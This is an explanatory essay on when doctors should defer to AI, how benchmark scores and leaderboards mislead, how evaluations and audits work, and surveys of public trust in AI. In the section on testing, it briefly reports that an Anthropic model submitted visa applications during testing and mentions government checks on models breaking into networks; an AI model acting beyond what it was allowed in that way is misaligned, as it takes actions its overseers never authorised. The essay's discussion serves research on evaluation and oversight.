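The reviewer is equally good in every row. Review stops being useful because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that the reviewer might wrongly overturn. For review to help with the 99.9% accurate system that Emanuel imagined, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than one in 2,500 correct answers.

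A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its results, because the formula does not include the reviewer's accuracy when working alone. If the AI has an error rate of 5%, a doctor who overrules it only when very sure might notice just 30% of its errors but spoil only 1% of its correct answers. Accuracy would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the more assertive reviewer in the table lowers it by almost 3 points.

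Inattention strengthens the case for deferring. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers. If the reviewer in the table noticed only a fifth of the errors, review would make the result 0.8 points worse, even with an AI that is wrong in one case out of five. A hospital could respond by deferring more or by getting its reviewers to pay attention, but the formula doesn't show which is cheaper.

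### What the formula leaves out

This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer fixes 20 wrong answers and makes 47.5 right ones wrong. If the fixed mistakes are missed heart attacks and the new ones are unnecessary blood tests, review is worth it. In this example, review breaks even when the average fixed mistake does about 2.4 times as much harm as the average new one.

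The formula also treats *d* as a single number, although reviewers may miss the errors that matter most. A rare disease that looks like a common one can mislead the doctor and the AI in the same way, and then the doctor's agreement is falsely reassuring. A second opinion is more useful when their errors differ. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either alone because the two made different mistakes. The study pooled answers rather than letting one doctor overrule the AI.

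Many medical answers are incomplete rather than simply right or wrong. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. When a plan is sensible but incomplete, a reviewer has no incorrect statement to notice, so *d* may be especially low for omissions.

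When Wu's team altered case details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse, so an error rate measured at one hospital may not hold at another that writes its notes differently. Doctors may also become worse at reviewing an AI's advice if they lose their skills by deferring to it. Emanuel himself wants hospitals to keep doctors who can work without AI, in case a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers down.

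Finally, doctors do more than review answers. Wachter compares them to a hotel doorman, who does more for guests than an automatic door can. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone. Wachter's point is a good reason to keep doctors involved, but it doesn't require giving them the final decision on every diagnosis.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of the 106 experiments in the JAMA argument, which were published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

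The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a doctor would.

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
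|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain why people improved the results in one and worsened them in the other. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 wrong answers to reach 90% accuracy. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

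This supports Emanuel's argument as a rule of thumb, but results varied widely between experiments. Most of them asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. A hospital could use the other 91% to learn whether AI helps its doctors, but not whether doctors with AI do better than the AI alone.

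Newer medical studies have mostly had similar results. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and suspected melanomas in six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) found the same order for rare diseases. But a trial with simulated primary care patients, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large advantage for either. Khosravi and Huo also cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. People and an AI agent together solved 31% of its tasks, people alone solved 19%, and the agent alone solved less than 1%.

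Wu's team ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they left out many of the model's good suggestions and scored below leading models alone. If they had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model as they had used it. No physician worked this way, and the scoring ignored the cost of unnecessary tests, but the result suggests that doctors can add an AI's suggestions to their own plans instead of either overruling or obeying it.

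Another option is to divide the cases between the AI and people. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The advice helped when the AI was confident and the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to radiologists, who would see its advice only when they were unsure themselves. In the 2026 update, people and AI also did better together when they divided the work, though the update can't show that the division caused the improvement. Rajpurkar's plan works only if the AI is usually right when it is confident, and someone has to measure that.

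### Accepting an answer and accepting the error rate

Suppose a skin clinic uses an AI to decide which moles to remove, and laboratory results show that it is wrong in 2% of cases. If a doctor there thinks a mole looks harmless but the AI says to remove it, it is reasonable for her to defer and remove it, because the record shows that the AI is right far more often than she is.

The clinic might then stop comparing the AI's decisions with laboratory results, on the grounds that the AI is better than its doctors. It would then also be deferring on whether the system works, which would be a mistake. The doctor deferred because the AI's error rate was 2%, and without the comparisons the clinic would no longer know whether that rate still held. The AI's reputation can't replace them, because it is based on earlier tests.

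Deferring to the AI on cases makes this measurement harder. When doctors decide independently, every disagreement with the AI is a possible error that somebody can investigate. Once they accept its answers, the records no longer show disagreements, even if the errors remain. Khosravi and Huo point out that an organisation sees only the results of the arrangement it uses. To learn how the doctors or the AI would have done alone, it has to repeat some cases that way. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing these cases at random, favouring those where a repeat would be most informative.

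People can measure the accuracy of a system that outperforms them by comparing its answers with facts that emerge later. A pathologist can check an AI's judgment of a mole by examining the removed tissue, without being better than the AI at judging moles from photographs. The clinic also needs to follow up on the moles that the AI left alone, or it won't count the cancers the AI missed. Comparing the AI with one doctor's opinion could be badly misleading. If the AI is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the doctor on 20%, independently of each other, they will disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI will be right in about five out of six of those disagreements. An auditor who took the doctor's opinion as the truth would conclude that the AI was wrong 23% of the time.

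The measurement doesn't require checking every case. In a random sample of 400, an error rate of 5% has a margin of about 2 points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from the 11% at which review became worthwhile in the example above. Personal experience is a much weaker guide. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) recounts legal scholar Michelle Mello's worry that a doctor who has seen the AI be right 20 times in a row will trust it the next time and get sued when it is wrong. An AI that is wrong 14% of the time would still get 20 cases in a row right about 5% of the time.

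Evaluators can use AI themselves if somebody checks its work. Before using language models to grade the treatment plans, Wu's team compared the models' grades with 1,410 judgments by physicians. The models agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Even a perfect result on 30 papers would be consistent with an error rate of almost 10%, so some of the evidence about deference depends on AI work that people have only lightly checked.

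Public claims about "AI" in general don't help a patient choose a system, because they don't give any system's error rate. At the end of September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). The AMA and five specialty societies answered that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise (Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). In Wu's test, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing carried that risk in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

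In August 2026, according to Axios, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing medical devices based on generative AI in much the same way as physicians. The comparison is limited because a supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight, while a doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination. If the model were replaced, a clinic would have to measure the error rate again.

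## How does a reputation for capability change the way systems are tested?

Most people who use an AI will never measure its error rate, so they rely on tests run by others, often the developer. A strong reputation could weaken those tests. Testers may ask for less evidence about a widely admired system, or stop testing it because they think they know the answer. But a reputation can also attract testers, especially when people fear what a system can do.

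### Publishing the best score

Developers who test their own models choose the tests, the conditions and which results to publish. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, companies have sometimes compared a new model with outdated scores from competitors. The best-documented dispute over self-selected results concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups.

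In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and could publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh's team submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from chance. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best score among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

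The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they report its result as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since more than half of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its own leaderboard.

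Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is good for users if the company then releases that model. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters, and the public got a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* describes rules that have since become stricter. If a company tests a model privately and then releases it, the score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score listed at an early release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the model differs. But companies may still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues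 had asked for all scores to be public and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

### Hiring an auditor

Independent evaluators have no reason to hide a bad score. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each promised to set up an in-house safety team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

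How much an auditor can find out depends on access and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit. Auditors at the lowest level spend a few weeks testing one system through a software interface, with a little confidential information. Auditors at the next level spend months, interview staff, read internal safety documents and can test the model with its safeguards switched off. A company could keep its December promise by commissioning either kind of audit. It would probably also choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

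The agreement covers safety, in particular whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. It does not mention advertised test scores, so a company could satisfy its auditor and still publish the best of 27 results.

### What the name of a test promises

An honestly obtained benchmark score can still mislead people who read it as a measure of some broad ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers reviewed, 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Most defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

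Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not show how well it handles awkward ones. The researchers consider another benchmark, GSM8K, a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

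The review involved a lot of judgment. When a second expert re-examined 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covered only conference papers, so it may have missed tests that companies publish themselves.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If the benchmarks are labelled accurately, two reasoning tests should rank the models in a similar order and agree less closely with a knowledge test. But capability tests with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label.

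This could mean that the labels are wrong, or that the models differ mainly in overall strength. The second possibility would count against Togelius's doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. However, the models ranged from very small to very large. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, the older ones would do better at both spelling and arithmetic, even though these are different skills. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

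Safety tests with the same label often gave conflicting results. BBQ, for example, is supposed to measure social bias, but models' accuracy on it tracked their scores on reasoning tests more closely than their scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias test companies report when they release a model, so a buyer who sees a high BBQ score may mistake good reasoning for fairness.

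### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Testers can guard against interpreting results generously by writing down in advance what they are measuring and which results would count against the system. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) took this approach with three leading models. The researchers fixed their predictions, exact prompts, pass/fail criteria and grading software before collecting data, because they worried that testers can easily reword criteria written in ordinary language once they know the results.

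A preregistered plan is hard to trust if the testers could have tried out the models privately beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan to test models that do not exist yet. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models and registered the full plan on March 25, 2026, including rules for which future models would qualify. They then ran it on six models that came out later, so they could not have known in advance which set-up would give favorable results on those models.

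The date of a plan matters as much as its contents. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI's abilities, describes its plan as time-stamped before the paper went online, which does not by itself show that the plan came before the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is stricter and asks for a public plan dated before the test is fully built. *STREAM* asks developers to state what would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they registered this in advance, and how long they had to interpret the results before releasing the model.

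Good criteria take work to write. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give the example of a chatbot for a measles outbreak that must not increase the risk of transmission. Two testers could easily disagree about whether an answer increases that risk, so Hollek and colleagues split the rule into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the chatbot asks about vaccination when it doesn't know a person's status. Experts give more weight to the checks where failure would do more harm. Hollek and colleagues are promoting their own method, and their example doesn't show that it finds more failures than other methods, but anyone who reads the list of checks can see what the test left out.

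### When a test becomes too easy

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

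A saturated test hides differences that may still matter. On a test of 50 problems, a model that fails 2% of the time would get a perfect score in about 36% of attempts, while one that fails 0.1% of the time would get one in about 95%. If both got perfect scores, the scores would not show that one makes 20 times as many mistakes.

The jump from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months is a huge gain in ability. A near-perfect score weakens scrutiny only if people conclude that mathematics no longer needs testing. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a model can score well without writing a complete proof. Proofs on unsolved problems are harder to test because nobody has an answer key, a difficulty that the mathematicians who examined OpenAI's October manuscripts faced.

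Saturated tests are still worth running because they can reveal when an update makes a model worse. If an update damaged a model's ability in mathematics, for example, its score might fall from 98% to 80%. A team that had dropped the test because the model had "mastered" it could miss the problem.

### Feeling faster

Some people judge a tool by how it feels to use. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Joel Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, compared such impressions with measurements. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

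The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%, and a slowdown anywhere in that range means they were wrong. A company that had only surveyed these developers would have concluded that the tools were a success.

In METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a small slowdown. The tools had improved since the first trial, so the different results do not contradict each other, and citing the first trial as a measure of today's AI understates what it can do.

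METR also thought that the new figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were probably tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part at all if they had to work without AI half the time. So the developers' high opinion of the tools made the tools harder to measure, and in this case the error made AI look worse than it was. Their opinion may have come more from experience than from advertising, but it still weakened the comparison.

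### AI judges that rarely say no

Testing takes a lot of expert time, and evaluators increasingly use a language model to rate the answers. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such automated ratings with those of working scientists. They collected 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses without seeing the paper's own.

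The team then sent each paper's authors five of the AI's hypotheses. The authors rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided usable ratings. Three AI judges also rated hypotheses, following the same instructions.

Bao and colleagues use "AI rarely says no" partly to mean that the models seldom proposed that something has no effect, for example that a supplement does not improve sleep. Scientists do this in only 0.8% of papers, and the models did it much less. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did.

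The AI judges seldom rejected an idea. Scientists gave weak ideas very low ratings, but the AI judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Telling them to use extreme scores made little difference.

The AI judges often disagreed with the scientists about which ideas were better. This is a bigger problem than their generosity, which could easily be corrected by subtracting two points from every score. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A funder who used these judges to choose between proposals would often pick ones that the scientists considered worse.

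The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, for instance 6.67 against 4.36 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges may have favoured AI work, or the AI's ideas may really have been more novel. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not ask scientists to rate both kinds of hypothesis without knowing their origin. The scientists knew that the ideas they rated came from AI, and senior researchers were less willing to pursue those ideas, regardless of how highly they had rated them.

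Human experts often disagree with one another too. Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. When the team trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, its biology version picked, in 69% of pairs, the hypothesis that a scientist considered more novel. So a model can learn to judge more like experts if it is trained on enough of their judgments. The three AI judges were also far from the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

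Anyone who wants to use an AI judge can first compare it with experts on a sample, as Wu's team did with its treatment plans. Including some answers that experts know to be bad would also help, since a judge that passes those is not much use.

### More papers than reviewers

People who examine research claims also have more papers to read. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

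Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October despite the limit, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Most researchers probably never submitted three papers in a month, so the limit would not have affected them. The total might have risen even more without the limit.

Peer reviewers face the same pressure as arXiv moderators, who only screen papers, and they can use AI to keep up. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. If those reviewers used models like Bao's judges without reading the papers themselves, weak papers would have had an easier time getting accepted.

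The flood of papers can be explained without hype, because AI makes a paper quicker to write whatever the writer believes about the technology. It has not sped up careful reading as much. Some of the extra papers will be good, since AI has contributed to real discoveries. A limit on the number of papers therefore delays productive researchers as well as careless ones.

### Buying without a local test

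A system that passed its developer's tests can fail somewhere else. Epic, a major supplier of hospital records software in the United States, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Andrew Wong and colleagues checked it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

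Epic's sepsis model raised an alarm in 18% of the hospital stays studied but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis. The model scored 0.63 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, while Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

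This old sepsis prediction model shows how far a product can spread before anyone outside the company publishes a thorough test. A hospital with its own records of past sepsis cases could have run such a test before buying. We can't infer anything from this model about what today's AI can do with the same patients.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) found a similar gap at an emergency call centre in Ohio. The city had introduced a service that translates texts sent to 911, the US emergency number, from 55 languages. The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and nobody was checking whether the service met its goal of faster responses.

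Court and Downing visited the centre with two colleagues who tried the service in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali. The service was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it had trouble with dialect words and spellings. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers type in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested the Nepali was unsure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

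Two native speakers found these problems in a single visit, and Court and colleagues give no statistics on how often the service fails. The researchers also could not establish exactly which model the service used. Even with these faults, it could still help someone who is hiding from an attacker and can't speak, but Court and colleagues object to comparing it only with having no help at all. The centre already offers human interpreters for voice calls.

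The paper lists "AI has superhuman intelligence" among the misconceptions that mislead buyers, and suggests that a buyer might choose a seemingly superhuman translator to offer people something. But it does not report that anyone at the centre believed this. The staff were open to criticism and had invited the visitors in, but they seem to have lacked data and expertise, which a more modest advertisement would not have supplied.

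### Is the reputation to blame?

Many of these failures could have happened without hype. Epic kept the details of its model secret, which made outside testing harder, and local tests cost money that a call centre may not have. *STREAM* notes that AI companies often test models for dangerous abilities under intense time pressure because of their release schedules. It also notes that, outside AI, Volkswagen manipulated diesel emissions tests and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

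Weak tests may also help to create a reputation for capability. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that AI researchers have too narrow an idea of rigour. In their view, researchers care whether a calculation is correct but worry less about whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, which contributes to overblown claims about AI. Weak tests and reputation could also reinforce each other, since a model with an inflated score attracts admirers who then ask for less evidence.

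A reputation for capability has also brought more testing, since governments are unlikely to take such trouble over systems they consider weak. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US government test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, leads the work. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that a White House task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos the month Anthropic announced it.

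These examples suggest that a reputation for power may shift testing towards dangerous capabilities and away from everyday reliability. Governments test whether the strongest models can break into networks, while a call centre may buy a translation service that nobody has tested in the local dialect. This is a guess from a few cases, and the call centre might have skipped the test anyway.

An experiment could separate the effect of hype on testing from the effects of cost and secrecy. Researchers could ask several hundred public purchasing officers to plan the purchase of the same translation program, each with 40 working hours to divide between testing it and other preparations. Half would read that the program is "superhuman", and half would read its measured error rates in plain words. Within each half, some would also get a free set of test messages and full access to the program. If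 cost and secrecy explain the lack of testing, the test set and access should increase testing in both halves, and the word "superhuman" should make little difference. If hype matters, officers who read that word should plan fewer hours of testing even when they have the free test set and full access.

Data on real purchases would be more convincing than a paper exercise. OpenAI's mathematics release of October 6 raised AI's reputation without changing what it costs to test a translation program. Researchers could compare the share of agencies that tested AI products locally before and after that date, and do the same for ordinary software. If the share fell from 60% to 45% for AI and from 50% to 45% for ordinary software, the 10-point difference between the two falls would be evidence that reputation reduces testing. It would not be proof, because the government had announced its safety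 accord and renamed AI a week earlier. Repeating the comparison around other famous results would show whether the pattern holds.

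## What does exaggeration do to public trust?

An official who buys a translation program without testing it may believe it works well, or she may doubt it and buy it anyway because her budget is about to expire. Trust is a belief, in this case that the program translates well. Reliance is behaviour, such as sending out its translations without reading them. Trustworthiness is a property of the program, in this case how well it translates. Exaggeration can change the official's trust and reliance without changing the program's trustworthiness.

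Pollsters can ask people how much they trust AI systems, but an opinion poll cannot measure whether those systems are trustworthy. Pollsters can learn how much people rely on the systems only from what people admit or by observing their behavior.

### Wary people who use AI anyway

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest surveys on the subject. It is a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to pay for it. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online how willing they were to trust AI, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal information. Willingness is somewhere between belief and behaviour, since a person can be willing to rely on a program and never do so.

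Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The study's summary calls 54% of people "wary", which combines the unwilling with those who were neither. Yet 66% used AI regularly. The wary and the regular users add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people were both.

That combination can make sense. People thought better of AI's technical ability (65% agreed it was accurate and useful) than of its safety and ethics (52%). Someone may trust a chatbot to summarise a contract but not to keep it confidential. Pressure at work may also contribute, as 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Trust and frequency of use had a correlation of 0.48, so differences in trust account for only about a quarter of the variation in use (0.48² ≈ 0.23).

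The study also asked employees who use AI how often they had done certain things at work:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because AI could help | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

The summary reports the first row as two in three employees relying on output without evaluating it. That is correct only if it includes people who have rarely done so, but a reader could easily think that two in three workers habitually skip the check. Skipping it is also harmless for some tasks, such as finding a synonym. However, as Gillespie's team points out, people may underreport behaviour that embarrasses them.

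Employees who trusted AI more were less likely to examine its output critically, even after the researchers allowed for knowledge of AI and several other factors. This fits the worry that inflated trust reduces checking, but the cause could run the other way, because people who seldom check find few errors and so have little reason to lose trust. Employees with AI training were more likely to say that they regularly examined its output critically (53% against 40%), but they also reported more complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), perhaps because they were better at recognising their own lapses.

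Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, has studied behaviour directly. In *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Lieb (2025) reports that people who saw an AI summary above their search results in March 2025 were less likely to go on to other websites. Google doesn't show these summaries at random, so searches with a summary may have differed from those without one. Someone who only wants to know the height of a mountain may also have no need to click.

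### What worried Americans are worried about

More recent US polls also find that use is growing among people with a low opinion of AI. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), Pew found that 49% of adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expect AI to benefit society. Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026) reports that 60% of adults in the same survey read the AI summaries in Google's search results.

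In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They can report only the errors they noticed, so the figure does not measure how many others they believed.

People who are gloomy about AI's effects do not necessarily have a low opinion of its abilities. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), respondents could choose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", and 64% chose "too fast". Interviewing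 ended the day before the White House ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the order itself cannot have influenced the answers.

Someone might say "too fast" because she thinks chatbots are useless and companies are pushing them into everything, or because she believes the advertising and expects AI to take her job. If exaggeration makes AI seem more powerful than it is, it could raise the 64% figure without lowering anyone's trust in what a chatbot tells them.

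Age differences suggest that the two attitudes are separate. In the 47-country study, people under 35 were more likely than older people to use and trust AI at work. But *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that in the United States in June 2026, young adults were the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that their concern was still growing by August and connects it with jobs. The surveys covered different countries at different times, so they don't prove that the same young people hold both views. But someone who finds AI good at their work has more reason to fear for their job.

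The wording of a question matters just as much in medicine. In Gillespie's study, healthcare was the most trusted use of AI, with 52% willing to trust it. In June 2026, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, asked 3,488 US adults how comfortable they were with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Sixty percent were uncomfortable, twice as many as were comfortable. Most wanted a person to review the AI's work. A patient may believe that AI diagnoses well and still want this review, so that somebody is answerable for the decision.

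In 2025, Pew reported that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know the technology better, but many also make their living from it.

### Too much trust, or too little

Exaggerated claims about AI may lead some people to rely on it for work it does badly, and lead others, who have stopped believing such claims, to dismiss true ones.

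In *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) illustrates the first harm with an example from outside AI, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several world leaders promoted it based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. Some Covid patients then refused to join trials of other treatments because they assumed hydroxychloroquine would work best, and people who needed the drug for lupus faced shortages.

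The second harm can affect people who never exaggerated. Suppose a reader has followed 20 announcements about AI in medicine, 8 of which turned out to be inflated. If she cannot judge the next one herself, she can reasonably give it a 60% chance of being sound, however careful the researchers behind it were. Careful companies keep her trust if she tracks each company's record separately, but if she groups all the claims together as "AI", a bad chatbot also lowers her trust in a good program for reading X-rays.

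Trust in AI fell as its use spread. In the 17 countries that Gillespie's team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy dropped from 63% to 56%. Willingness to rely on them dropped from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, more employees began using AI at work.

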